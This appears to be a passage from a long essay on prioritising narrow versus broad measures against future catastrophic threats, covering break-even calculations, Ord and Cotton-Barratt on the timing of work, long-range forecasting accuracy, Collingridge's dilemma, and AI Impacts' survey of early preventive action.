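A problem may also lack funding because people have looked at it and decided that it isn't real, or that nobody can do anything about it. Few people now spend their careers preparing for the Last Judgement, but that alone doesn't make it a good use of effort. Imaginary dangers can receive as little funding as overlooked ones, so anyone who argues for working on a threat because it is neglected also needs to explain why it is neglected.

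One way to explain why a problem has been neglected is to ask who would have gained from solving it. If a company could have made a fortune from a solution and none has tried, the problem is probably very hard. But if the benefits would go to people all over the world, or to people not yet born, even an easy solution would have few buyers, so the lack of funding is weak evidence that the problem is hard.

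Governments took biological weapons seriously enough to ban them under the Biological Weapons Convention, so the treaty's tiny staff is poor evidence that the danger is imaginary. The danger may still be hard to reduce, since a larger staff might not stop a government determined to cheat. The asteroid survey is more encouraging, because $70 million was enough to find most of the largest objects.

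Doubts about whether a problem can be tackled should lower the estimate of what a measure would achieve, but not necessarily to zero. If there is a 50% chance that the problem is hopeless and a 50% chance that work on it would do ten times as much good as the best alternative, the work is still five times as good in expectation. It becomes worse than the alternative only if the chance of progress falls below 10%. If that chance is unclear, a small study first may be better than a large programme.

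### Few good options or many?

Greaves and Tarsney ask how many good ways there are to improve the far future. They distinguish a minimal and an expansive version of longtermism, roughly the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. The minimal version calls only for more work on existential risks from technology, and this may need less than 2% of world output. On the expansive version, there are very many different ways to make the far future much better, and they should affect nearly every decision people make.

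Greaves and Tarsney think the case for the minimal version of longtermism is much more robust. The effects of most actions become harder to predict the further ahead we look, but extinction is permanent, so preventing it has a lasting effect that we can foresee. It is less clear what would make better moral values or political institutions last, and people have been trying to influence both in competing directions for thousands of years. Greaves and Tarsney are also unconvinced that faster economic growth would do much for the far future. If human welfare eventually levels off, faster growth mainly gets us to the same level sooner.

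They do find a few promising exceptions, including settling space and investing money for philanthropists to spend much later. Most of the other measures with a fairly robust case reduce existential risks from technology. Thorstad is more sceptical, because he thinks most actions make no large, lasting difference to the far future. But he grants that the asteroid survey may have been an exception, and calls such cases "quite special".

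This supports concentrating on a few goals, but it doesn't show that the best measures are narrow. Greaves and Tarsney describe reducing technological risk as quite a broad category that includes keeping the peace between great powers and improving health systems. A planner could therefore accept everything they say about the far future and still fund broad measures such as diplomacy.

### A break-even calculation

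A simple model shows how these considerations fit together. The numbers are only an illustration.

In this example, two measures cost the same. The narrow one targets a threat, k, which has a 10% chance of arising. It prevents 30% of the deaths from k if k takes the form the planner expected, and none otherwise. The planner puts the probability of having expected the right form at q. The broad measure prevents 5% of the deaths from any threat. The chances of all the threats, including k, add up to 20%, and each threat would kill a million people.

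In expectation, the narrow measure saves q × 0.1 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 lives, or 30,000 × q. The broad measure saves 0.05 × 0.2 × 1,000,000, or 10,000. The narrow measure therefore wins if q is more than one third. With a for the share of deaths that the narrow measure prevents, b for the broad measure's share, and p for the probability of each threat, the general condition is:

q × p_k × a > b × (the sum of all p)

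If q is 0.5, the narrow measure saves 15,000 lives, 50% more than the broad one. If q is 0.2, it saves 6,000, which is fewer than the broad one. Neglectedness has no separate symbol because a and b describe the effect of the next sum of money, which already reflects how neglected each field is. If the narrow measure's field is neglected and the broad one's is crowded, a planner should expect a higher a and a lower b.

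The table shows how the break-even value of q moves when the assumptions change.

| Assumptions | Lives saved by the narrow measure if k takes the expected form | Lives saved by the broad measure | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 30,000 | 10,000 | 33% |
| The broad measure also saves 5,000 people from everyday dangers | 30,000 | 15,000 | 50% |
| Threat k would kill five million people | 150,000 | 30,000 | 20% |
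| Threat k would kill five million people, and the broad measure does nothing against it | 150,000 | 5,000 | 3% |

The result here depends heavily on the broad measure's side benefit of 5,000 lives. If that benefit were 20,000 lives, the narrow measure could at best match the broad one, even if the planner were certain about the form of the threat. But if each threat would kill a billion people instead of a million, a side benefit of either size would hardly change the result. This is one reason a health ministry pays close attention to everyday benefits, while people who worry about human extinction often ignore them.

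Making k five times as deadly helps the narrow measure, but the broad measure also saves more people from k, which offsets part of that gain. However deadly k becomes, the break-even q can't fall below b divided by a, which is one sixth in this example. The break-even q changes most in the last row, where the broad measure no longer works against the worst threat.

The most important assumption is therefore that the broad measure works as well against the worst threat as against the others, and this is very hard to check. A ministry can measure how well ventilation stops influenza, but not how well it would stop a virus designed to spread through hospitals. In the original example, the break-even q would be about 7% if the broad measure prevented 1% of deaths, and 100% if it prevented 15%. Few planners could say with confidence whether the true figure is closer to 1% or 15%. The value of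 q is also uncertain, and usually lower for threats further in the future.

### Holding both kinds

A planner with a large budget can fund both measures. If returns diminish, it makes sense to spend on the better one until another dollar there would achieve no more than a dollar spent on the other.

Suppose that returns are logarithmic, with each doubling of spending saving 15,000 lives on the narrow measure and 10,000 on the broad one, and that nobody else funds either. The value of the next dollar spent on each measure is then proportional to its figure divided by the amount already spent on it. The best split makes these values equal, which puts 60% of the budget into the narrow measure and 40% into the broad one. If q drops from 0.5 to 0.2, a doubling on the narrow measure saves only 6,000 lives, and its share falls to about 38%. A mistake about q that would reverse an all-or-nothing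 choice therefore moves only part of the budget.

In *The Precipice*, Ord recommends a similar rule, which he credits to Cotton-Barratt. If several risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, the world should divide its money in proportion to how much each adds to the total risk. By Ord's estimates, AI would get three times as much as engineered pandemics. The rule's results are only as reliable as those estimates, and the two risks could easily differ in tractability by more than a factor of three.

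Logarithmic returns also affect how much should be spent in total. In an example from Greaves and Tarsney, the world divides its output between reducing existential risk and present consumption, and currently spends 0.001% on reducing the risk. If the next dollar spent on the risk does ten times as much good as a dollar given to someone in extreme poverty, the ideal share is about 0.25% of world output, which is already about 250 times the current share. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the ideal share is about 71%. People who accept the standard case for longtermism hold views across this range, so the model doesn't determine how much they should spend.

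Greaves and Tarsney also consider how the best mix of narrow and broad measures might change as spending grows. Returns to narrow work, such as AI safety research and arms treaties, might diminish so quickly that a small fraction of world output would be enough for it. The best remaining ways to reduce the risk would then be good government, a working economy and a well-educated population. In that case, narrow work should come first because it is cheap and neglected, and most of the later money should go to broad measures. They find this somewhat more plausible than a future in which most people work on projects such as asteroid defence and live on basics such as rice and beans.

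Todd notes in *What would actually reduce AI risk* that people disagree about whether to pause AI development or speed it up, and about whether one project or many should build it. Because of this uncertainty, Todd prefers measures that help, or at least do little harm, according to many of these views, and then looks for the most neglected ones relative to what they could achieve. This can lead to a narrow measure, since people who disagree about almost everything else may still want the same safeguard.

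Diminishing returns favour a mixture for the world as a whole, but not necessarily for each donor. If others already spend $100 million on the broad measure and nothing on the narrow one, a foundation with $10 million should give all of it to the narrow one in either version of the example. That would raise the narrow measure's share of total spending to only 9%, far below 38% or 60%. Someone with $1,000 has too little to affect the returns in either field, and does best to give it all to whichever measure is better at the time.

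A mixture can also be a mistake if a measure achieves nothing until it is complete. Suppose the ministry has 10 million and its vaccine would cost all of it to develop. Splitting the money equally would buy an unfinished vaccine and half as much ventilation as the full sum would. Unless someone else will pay for the rest of the vaccine, the ministry should spend everything on one or the other.

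## How the time left before a threat changes the choice

A planner who expects a threat in thirty years can change the mix of narrow and broad measures over time, for example by spending some of the money on general capacity in the first decade and the rest on a specific defence in the third. In a short essay from July 2014, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Toby Ord tried to work out which kinds of work should come first. He was writing about risks to humanity's survival, but most of his reasoning also applies to a health ministry preparing for an epidemic.

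### Ord's five factors

Ord gave nearsightedness as one general reason to wait, meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see its form, its likelihood and the best ways to tackle it. He imagines a woman who thinks AI is the largest existential risk and spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI systems safer. She might then discover that another risk was larger, that a different part of the AI problem was more important, that ordinary AI researchers were going to do the same work anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation. She couldn't be blamed for not knowing this in advance, but Ord thinks she exposed herself unnecessarily to bad luck, because she could have done the work later with better information.

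Broad work can also have one of these problems, since someone else might have built the new school anyway. The other problems mostly make a narrow measure less likely to fit the threat when it comes, and the break-even point between narrow and broad measures depends on how likely it is to fit.

Ord also gave four reasons to start some work early. One is course setting, which means finding out which direction an effort should take and moving it that way. Suppose a group has twenty years to prepare and starts by training virologists when it needs engineers. If it discovers the mistake in year two rather than year nineteen, it has eighteen years to correct it instead of one.

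Self-improvement is also more valuable when done early. Ord uses the term for a lasting gain in what a person or organisation can do, with little upkeep. A degree is worth more at twenty than at sixty because there are more years in which to use it. The same goes for political influence and for changes that make an organisation less likely to collapse. Upkeep matters because an emergency team that forgets its drills within a year or two gains little from learning them thirty years ahead.

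Early work can also increase the labour or money available later. Ord's simplest example is earning money and investing it, which might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Persuading people to join a cause can work faster, and he thought one early hour spent on this could well produce a hundred later ones. Over thirty years, that requires growth of about 17% a year. Ord expected growth to slow once the people easiest to interest had joined, and he warned that a movement that grows too fast might change its values or fall apart.

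The last reason to start early is serial depth, the number of steps that have to happen one after another. However many builders a skyscraper has, they can't start on the tenth floor until they have finished the ninth. If a research problem has twelve such steps and each takes two years, it needs 24 years, and extra money in the final decade won't make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this factor, because the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. But companies seldom take on projects that need decades, so their experience may be a poor guide to research that does.

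Ord concluded that people should build general capacity and set the course first, and leave most direct work until later, with enough time for the steps that must be done in sequence. In a survey of 174 experts that he cited, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. He therefore expected 25 to 35 years to pass before most of the risk from AI arrived. Twelve years later, the EA Forum featured a copy of the essay from the Global Priorities Project and asked readers whether people had spent the intervening decade on the right things.

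Ord found it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. If he meant both figures relative to the same later research, someone who switched from early technical work to early movement building would achieve more than a hundred times as much. But he didn't calculate either figure, and he called for quantitative models.

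The tenfold gain is hard to get from investment alone. At 3% a year, money takes almost eighty years to grow tenfold, and doing so in 25 years would require a return of nearly 10% a year. Ord's figure therefore depends on a movement that keeps attracting people, or on course setting that prevents a serious mistake.

Ord also allowed some exceptions for early specialist work. People may need research to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts of it deserve attention. Early research can also make a subject respectable enough for universities to take up, and a movement with nothing concrete to show may struggle to raise money. Ord thought these exceptions fitted his general view because the early research is valuable for its effects on course setting and growth.

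This is reasonable, but it makes the exceptions very wide. People learn something from nearly any serious research on a neglected threat, and the research might attract others to the subject. Calling a project "direct work" therefore doesn't show that it should wait. It is more useful to ask what people would learn from the project that would change what they did next.

### How quickly do forecasts get worse?

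Ord's argument for delay depends on how nearsighted people are, which he did not try to measure. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, reviewed the limited research comparing shorter and longer forecasts and found that forecasts consistently become less accurate the further ahead they reach. He also argued on theoretical grounds that accuracy should decline, because in a complex system a tiny difference at the start can lead to a very different result. But he knew of no set of forecasts for more than a century ahead that could be used to measure accuracy over such periods.

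One of the studies he cited, by Fye and colleagues in 2013, found that about 38% of technology forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those for longer periods did. A forecast counted as a success if it missed the date of the event by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. The longer forecasts did worse despite having a wider margin, which was six years for a twenty-year forecast and eighteen months for a five-year one.

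Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported a much better record. They asked ten senior US Army scientists to judge 81 predictions from the 1990s about ground warfare technology in 2020. The average score was 0.76, where 1 means entirely true and 0 means not true at all. Predictions about gathering and handling information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

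Some of the gap between the two studies' results probably comes from how they scored predictions. Kott and Perconti counted a prediction as true if a working version of the technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even if it had appeared fifteen years early. Fye and colleagues tested whether the forecaster had the date roughly right. It may be easier to predict what will become possible than when. If so, forecasts would help a planner choose a measure but not decide when to begin.

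Kott and Perconti also did not count technologies that no one had predicted, which they considered a profound limitation. An army could correctly predict most of the weapons it faced and still lose to one it did not foresee.

The most direct test is *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023). In 1988 and 1997, specialists and other well-informed people estimated how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that certain borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers in 2022 using the Brier score, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

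The table compares the specialists with a simple rule that gives every case the same probability, equal to how often the event happened. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance, so the rule is a fairly demanding standard.

| Years ahead | Nuclear weapons, specialists | Nuclear weapons, simple rule | Borders, specialists | Borders, simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
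| 10 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Errors grew on both subjects the further ahead the forecasts looked, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Part of the growth came from harder questions rather than weaker foresight, since more borders change in 25 years than in five, and the simple rule's errors grew too. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists still had only half as much error as that rule, while the border specialists had lost most of their advantage over it. On average, the nuclear specialists gave a 72% chance to the cases in which a country did declare itself a nuclear power within 25 years, and 9% to the others.

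This is encouraging, but the samples were small. Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give long-range forecasters a fair chance of doing well.

Older forecasts are even harder to learn from. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting*, looked for lessons in them on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and found very few. Many were too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without defining "reliable". Few forecasters had stated how confident they were, and there was usually no simple rule to compare their forecasts with.

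How fast foresight fades may also depend on what is being predicted. In an online discussion of Muehlhauser's article *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a former trader in prediction markets pointed out that anyone can predict that the Sun will exist in ten years, but nobody can predict a coin toss, however soon it happens. Planners therefore cannot apply Ord's figure of under a tenth as a discount to every threat. It may be far too harsh for nuclear proliferation, where specialists could already see which countries had weapons programmes, but about right for a technology that nobody has yet built.

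### When nobody knows the date

Ord's advice works best if the threat is decades away, and people can be wrong about that in either direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports results from a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in their subjects and others were superforecasters, meaning people with proven forecasting records. Among other things, they forecast how well AI systems would do on three tests. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts gave probabilities of about 21%, 25% and 44% to the results that AI systems went on to achieve, and the superforecasters gave 9%, 7% and 20%. Both groups expected slower progress than there was on all three tests, although three short-range questions are not much evidence.

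*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that uncertainty about when a threat will arrive is a reason to start some specific work early. Extra work on a problem brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on it later. Only people working now can prepare for an early arrival, and each extra piece of work they do makes more difference in that case because most of the later work won't have happened yet.

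The argument is easiest to follow with numbers. With logarithmic returns, as in the earlier funding examples, the value of one more unit is proportional to 1 divided by the total work that people will have done when the threat arrives. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the threat comes early, after 10 units of work, and an 80% chance that it comes late, after 100 units. One more unit of work is then worth:

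- for an early arrival, 0.2 × 1/10 = 0.02
- for a late arrival, 0.8 × 1/100 = 0.008

A unit aimed at an early arrival is worth two and a half times as much as one aimed at a later arrival, even though an early arrival is only a quarter as likely. The two units would be worth the same if the chance of an early arrival were one in eleven, or about 9%.

As Cotton-Barratt warned, the choice depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish. If the value of an extra unit fell with the square root of the total instead, the two figures would be about 0.063 and 0.080, and preparing for the late arrival would be better.

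The same example shows when nearsightedness is reason enough to wait. Suppose a planner can do a unit of specific work now or save it until the early period has passed. Saved work is worth 0.008, because it achieves nothing if the threat has already come. Work done now could help whether the threat comes early or late, so it would be worth 0.028 if it were as well aimed as later work. If Ord's discount of nine tenths applied to all of it, it would be worth only 0.0028, and the planner should wait.

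However, the discount on work done now should be smaller if the threat comes early. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that we have a better idea of what will be useful against a threat that comes soon, presumably because it will look more like something people can already study. If work done now keeps half its value if the threat comes early and a tenth if it comes late, its total value is 0.0108, compared with 0.008 for waiting. Ord and Cotton-Barratt can therefore both be right, because nearsightedness is mostly a reason to delay work that would help only if the threat came late.

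Cotton-Barratt applied his model to AI, comparing an arrival within twenty years with one in the fifty years after that. By the median estimates of his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, current work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem, and the late problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these figures gives 3.3, so direct work on the early problem would be about three times as valuable as direct work on the late one.

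Cotton-Barratt then tried a model in which work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. A project that raises the work done so far by 1% then keeps the total 1% higher at every later date. This removes the advantage of the early problem's short deadline, so only the work already done on each problem counts. By the median estimate, the late problem had already received about three times as much work as the early one, so an extra unit of work would achieve three times as much on the early problem. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives work on the early problem 0.66 times the value of work on the late one, which makes late work about one and a half times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

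Cotton-Barratt's colleagues also gave very different estimates. Using the lowest estimate of each figure in the first model gives a ratio of about 0.12, while using the highest gives about 150. This range is too wide to determine which problem deserves more work, but the model does show that a low probability is not enough reason to ignore an early arrival. Cotton-Barratt suspected that people would neglect early arrivals anyway because they don't want to look foolish. Someone who spends twenty years preparing for a 1% chance will probably seem to have wasted that time, and in hindsight the chance may look like zero.

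The most useful work can differ depending on when a threat comes, so a plan for the average date may suit neither an early threat nor a late one. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a post on the EA Forum, gives the example of climate change. If climate change has very large effects within the next decade, the likely cause is an unforeseen feedback in the climate rather than gradual warming from industry. Someone worried about the next decade might study those feedbacks, while someone worried about the end of the century might work on replacing coal.

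### Collingridge's dilemma

Some measures become harder to carry out the longer people wait. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and daily habits depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

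When cars were new, a British royal commission thought their most serious problem was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Governments could have planned cheaply for traffic and pollution at that stage, but hardly anyone could have predicted either well enough to justify rules.

This dilemma comes from both poor foresight and the rising cost of change. The rising cost is a reason to act early even when knowledge is poor. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safety rule would cost an industry 1 million now or 20 million once its factories are running, and that there is a 10% chance the technology turns out to be harmful enough to need the rule. The expected cost of waiting is then 2 million, twice the cost of acting now.

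But regulators who act now might guard against the wrong harm, as rules about dust would have done. If they have a 40% chance of choosing the right one, there is a 60% chance that the early rule is useless and the industry still faces the expected cost of 2 million. Acting now then has an expected cost of 2.2 million (1 million for the early rule plus 60% of 2 million), slightly more than the 2 million for waiting. In this example, acting now is cheaper only if regulators have a better than even chance of picking the right harm. Including any damage the technology does before the later rule takes effect would favour acting sooner.

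Collingridge recommended choices that people could correct later, and in which mistakes would come to light quickly and do little damage, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. For example, a government might issue licences that expire after ten years, or avoid relying on a single design of power station. These are early measures, but they are also fairly broad, since they make it easier to respond to whatever harm appears.

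Such advice is less helpful if nobody can withdraw the technology. A government can't recall an organism that has spread through the wild, even if it cancels the licence. If people can control something only at the start, they have to decide based on what they know then.

### The value of waiting

Economists have studied a similar choice between taking an irreversible step now and learning more first. In a 1974 paper on environmental preservation, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that waiting itself has value in such cases, and that people overlook this value if they compare acting now only with never acting.

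For example, suppose a government is considering flooding a valley to build a dam. There is a 60% chance that demand for electricity will grow, in which case the dam will be worth 40 million more than the valley. Otherwise it will be worth 40 million less. Building it now has an expected value of 24 million minus 16 million, or 8 million, so it looks like a good idea.

But suppose the government could wait five years, see whether demand had grown, and build only if it had. Even if the delay cost 5 million of the benefit, the expected value would be 60% of 35 million, or 21 million. The extra 13 million comes from avoiding an irreversible mistake. If the government could drain the valley and restore it for nothing, it would have no reason to wait.

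This seems to support Ord's advice to put off specific work, since money and staff time spent on the wrong defence cannot be recovered. However, with a dangerous threat, the irreversible event may be the disaster rather than the decision to prepare. For example, suppose there is a 40% chance that the sea is rising fast enough to threaten a coastal town. A wall would cost 10 million, and in five years a survey will show whether the town needs one. If the danger is real, there is a 10% chance that a flood will cause 100 million in damage before then.

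Building the wall now costs 10 million. If the town waits, it has a 40% chance of paying for the wall later, an expected cost of 4 million, and a 4% chance of losing 100 million to a flood in the meantime, which adds another 4 million. Waiting is therefore slightly cheaper, at an expected cost of 8 million. But if the flood would destroy the town for good, at a loss of 1,000 million, the expected cost of waiting rises to about 44 million and the town should build now.

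The size of the loss explains much of that difference, but permanence also matters on its own. After an ordinary flood, the town can use the survey to protect itself from the next one. If the first flood destroys the town, the survey is useless, so waiting has no benefit in the case where the town most needed the information.

Sometimes both the threat and the measure against it are irreversible. A government might release a foreign insect to eat a crop pest, and be unable to remove it if it starts eating something else. Irreversibility is then a reason for caution about both acting and not acting, and the choice depends on how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. A small trial on an island might be better than releasing the insect everywhere or doing nothing.

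Waiting also helps only if information arrives in the meantime. The town in the example learns about the sea because somebody carries out the survey. If everyone waits for a threat to become clearer and nobody studies it, they may know little more in five years than they do now. This is why Ord's exception for research into whether a risk is credible matters so much, even though that research is often specific to one threat.

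### Which tasks to start now

These arguments suggest starting a task now if delay would probably do more harm than good. To estimate the harm, a planner can compare the years the task needs, counting only steps that must follow one another, with the years left before the threat has a serious chance of arriving. Cryptographers make a similar comparison, known as Mosca's inequality, when they decide how soon to replace an encryption method. Delay does more harm if the task will become harder later, as Collingridge feared. The benefit of waiting is the chance to learn that the task is unnecessary or find a better or cheaper way to do it.

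The planner only has to decide on the next stage, because people can stop or change direction when they learn more. General capacity and course setting are usually worth starting early, since they lose little value if the forecast is wrong. A narrow task that takes six months can usually wait if people will have at least six months' warning.

Slow, cheap tasks that help against only one threat are a harder case, because Ord's advice seems to rule them out. Suppose a fungus is killing one species of tree on another continent, and a forestry service is considering breeding resistant trees. Breeding takes three generations of ten years each, because the trees have to grow before breeders can test and cross them. It costs 100,000 a year, or 1 million for the first generation.

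The service thinks there is a 20% chance that the fungus will reach the country in the next sixty years, and that it is equally likely to arrive in any of those years. The fungus would cause 500 million in damage. If the breeders finish in time, they have a 30% chance of preventing that damage.

A ten-year delay adds one sixth of 20%, or about 3.3 percentage points, to the chance that the fungus arrives before the trees are ready. Multiplying this by the 30% chance of success and the 500 million of damage gives an expected loss of 5 million. The first generation costs 1 million, so the service should start now, even though the fungus has an 80% chance of never arriving.

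That calculation assumes that the first ten years of breeding will still be useful when people know more, but the fungus might change, or someone might invent a faster way to breed trees. Starting now is worth the money if the early work has at least a one in five chance of staying useful. With Ord's figure of a tenth, starting now would be worth only 500,000, and the service should wait. But Ord's discount seems too pessimistic here, because he was thinking of research on AI systems that did not yet exist, whereas this fungus is already killing trees and the breeders can test seedlings against it.

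The result would also change if breeding were faster or more expensive. If it took two years, the service could wait until the fungus reached a neighbouring country. If the first generation cost 20 million, the service would do better to spend a little on tracking the fungus and decide later. The threat also has to be likely enough. If the fungus had only a 2% chance of arriving, the delay would cost 500,000, half the first generation's actual price of 1 million. The service therefore shouldn't start a breeding programme against every tree disease just because each programme is cheap.

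## The search for past cases of early, narrow action

The case for breeding resistant trees depends partly on assuming the breeders have a 30% chance of success. Planners have to guess at figures like this, and they can check a guess by looking at how often similar efforts have worked. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers at MIRI and AI Impacts looked for people in the past who had prepared early for one specific danger.

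The search was an attempt to answer a doubt about AI safety work. In 2015, Alexander Berger, then at GiveWell, discussed why such work looked unpromising to him, and Grace drew six features from the conversation. None is unique to AI, so the doubt also applies to preparing for any other distant and unfamiliar danger.

### Six reasons for doubt

A threat is novel if it is relatively unlike earlier problems, so planners have no old solution to adapt. AI Impacts gave poverty in retirement as an example of a threat that isn't novel. People prepare for it decades ahead, but they can copy others who have already faced it.

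Low scientific concern means that highly credentialed scientists are not very worried about a threat. They may be right, in which case there is nothing to prevent. Even if they are wrong, their lack of concern probably keeps money and skilled people away from work on it.

A prediction counts as complex if it is more complicated than the basic physics of climate change. Carbon dioxide traps heat, so more of it should warm the planet. A forecast about a future weapon, by contrast, may depend on how several technologies develop and which governments want the weapon, and a mistake about either could make the preparation useless.

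A specific solution is a narrow measure. Grace included this feature because she expected people to do generally useful work more often and to get more value from it in the end. That is a weaker reason for doubt than the others, because it has little bearing on whether the work will stop the threat. A vaccine that is useless against other viruses is no less likely to work against its own. Narrowness may still lower the odds of success indirectly, since a narrow project has little to show its funders until the threat appears, and they may give up.

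Little feedback means that people get one attempt and cannot learn from their mistakes, either because the danger comes only once or because each mistake does too much harm. Grace points out that an intermediate measure can sometimes help. Suppose people fear that climate change will halt the ocean current that warms Europe. They can't practise preventing this, but if they are confident that the risk depends closely on the level of carbon dioxide, they can check whether their efforts are affecting that level.

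The last feature is early action, taken at least fifteen years ahead of the threat. A project that long relies on less accurate forecasts and has more time to lose its staff or funding.

These features tend to occur together. A threat that is decades away is more likely to be unprecedented, and scientists have less reason to worry about it yet. Lowering the odds six times, once for each feature, would therefore count some weaknesses more than once.

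### Did such efforts fail, or did nobody try?

AI Impacts noted that if very few efforts with these features have succeeded, the reason could be that they tend to fail or that people rarely make them. Five successes would be a success rate of 50% if people had made ten attempts, but only 0.5% if they had made a thousand. Only a low success rate would justify pessimism, and calculating it requires knowing how many attempts failed.

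Cases with all six features would be rare even if such efforts usually worked. If each feature occurred independently in 30% of efforts against future dangers, fewer than one effort in a thousand would have all six. The real share is probably higher because the features tend to occur together, but one would still expect a short list of successes.

There is a little evidence that people often predict a danger and then do almost nothing about it. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (April 2014), Grace asked Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, whether he knew of other people who had predicted a problem many years ahead and done anything useful about it. He gave examples of predictions but none of useful action. For example, he said that many people at the end of the Second World War expected "push-button" wars with nuclear-tipped rockets, but did little beyond investing in the technology.

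AI Impacts then offered money for examples, as Grace announced in *Introducing research bounties* (2015). It would usually pay between $20 and $100 for a one-sentence description of someone acting against a risk at least fifteen years away, along with a source for the dates. The offer closed in November 2016.

AI Impacts' list, last updated in October 2017, had only four entries, all about nuclear weapons. Three were efforts by Szilárd: his secret patent, his campaign to keep research from Germany, and the letter that he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt. The fourth was *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs that burn indefinitely and leave battlefields uninhabitable. Wells wrote it eighteen years before the discovery of the neutron, so it was certainly early, but AI Impacts called it only a moderately good example. It is unclear whether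 Wells was trying to reduce the danger.

Four entries about one threat are far too few to estimate a success rate. Finding only four also isn't strong evidence that such efforts are rare, because $100 pays for little archival research.

### The 2020 survey

AI Impacts searched more widely in 2020, in a survey that took ten to twenty hours. It looked for action taken a decade or more ahead, a looser standard than fifteen years, and collected 20 leads through internet searches, friends and colleagues, and another bounty. Some leads were people, such as Clair Patterson, who campaigned against leaded petrol. Others were single actions, such as the installation of the Moscow–Washington hotline, or whole threats, such as solar storms.

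Rick Korzekwa spent about half an hour on each lead and rated it from 0 to 10 on each of Berger's six features and on the severity of the threat. A high rating meant a close match, so a case with very little feedback got a high rating for feedback. He scored 19 leads and left out one, a 2006 conference on encryption that could withstand quantum computers, because he could not find enough information about it. For comparison, he also scored Szilárd's actions and the Asilomar conference, both of which Grace had already studied in depth.

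Each case's total was a weighted average of its ratings, with these weights:

| Criterion | Weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Years in advance | 20 | 45% |
| Little feedback | 10 | 23% |
| Complex prediction | 5 | 11% |
| Novelty | 3 | 7% |
| Severity | 2 | 5% |
| Low scientific concern | 2 | 5% |
| Specificity of the solution | 2 | 5% |

Korzekwa used a formula to turn years of lead time into ratings. The formula gave 2.75 for action at the last moment, 7.1 for a ten-year lead, and 9.6 for a twenty-year lead.

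The next table gives the scores of the main cases, and what made each a poorer match for an early, narrow effort without feedback.

| Case | Score | Where the match was weak or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Szilárd's actions (for comparison) | 7.24 | He may have expected the weapon in less than fifteen years |
| Antibiotic resistance | 7.11 | Feedback seems to have been available throughout |
| Open Quantum Safe, a project on encryption | 6.80 | AI Impacts found little about how it began |
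| Preparation for solar storms | 6.74 | Scientists already invest heavily in the problem |
| The Nordic seed bank | 6.74 | The losses it guards against could happen at any time |
| The Swiss National Redoubt, a system of defences | 6.60 | It was more a large investment than a search for a solution |
| The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 6.14 | It may have needed hard bargaining more than complex forecasts |
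| Panama disease, a fungus that kills banana plants | 6.12 | Growers and scientists had many chances to learn |
| The Asilomar conference (for comparison) | 5.70 | The feared experiments were already possible |
| Hurricane Katrina | 4.18 | Earlier hurricanes had taught useful lessons |
| Clair Patterson's campaign | 3.74 | The lead was already there |
| The US–Soviet missile gap | 3.22 | People were reacting to a problem they thought they already had |

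The average was about 5.6. AI Impacts found no clear example of what it called prescient action, but said six cases might turn out to be examples on further study. It considered antibiotic resistance and the Non-Proliferation Treaty the most promising.

The high score for antibiotic resistance depends on a questionable date. In his 1945 Nobel lecture, Alexander Fleming warned that people who could buy penicillin in shops might take too little of it and make microbes resistant. AI Impacts dated this warning more than twenty years before the first documented cases of penicillin-resistant bacteria, but doctors were already finding resistant staphylococci in hospitals in the 1940s. If Korzekwa credited Fleming with a twenty-year lead and the true figure was zero, the case's total would drop by 3.1 points to about 4.0, below Hurricane Katrina's.

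AI Impacts also expected two cases to be harder to learn from because their predictions were so far from reality. One was preparation for a religious apocalypse, and the other was *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich's book about overpopulation, and the campaigning that followed. It is fair to leave both out of a study of early action because they came only five to ten years before the predicted disasters. But a search that excludes cases for bad forecasts will undercount failures, since a bad forecast is one of the main ways a narrow measure can fail.

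### Was feedback really plentiful?

Korzekwa's clearest finding was that people usually had more feedback than he expected. The average rating for lack of feedback was 3.8, and no case scored above 7. The Swiss, for instance, could watch other countries' wars to learn which equipment and tactics might work against a likely enemy.

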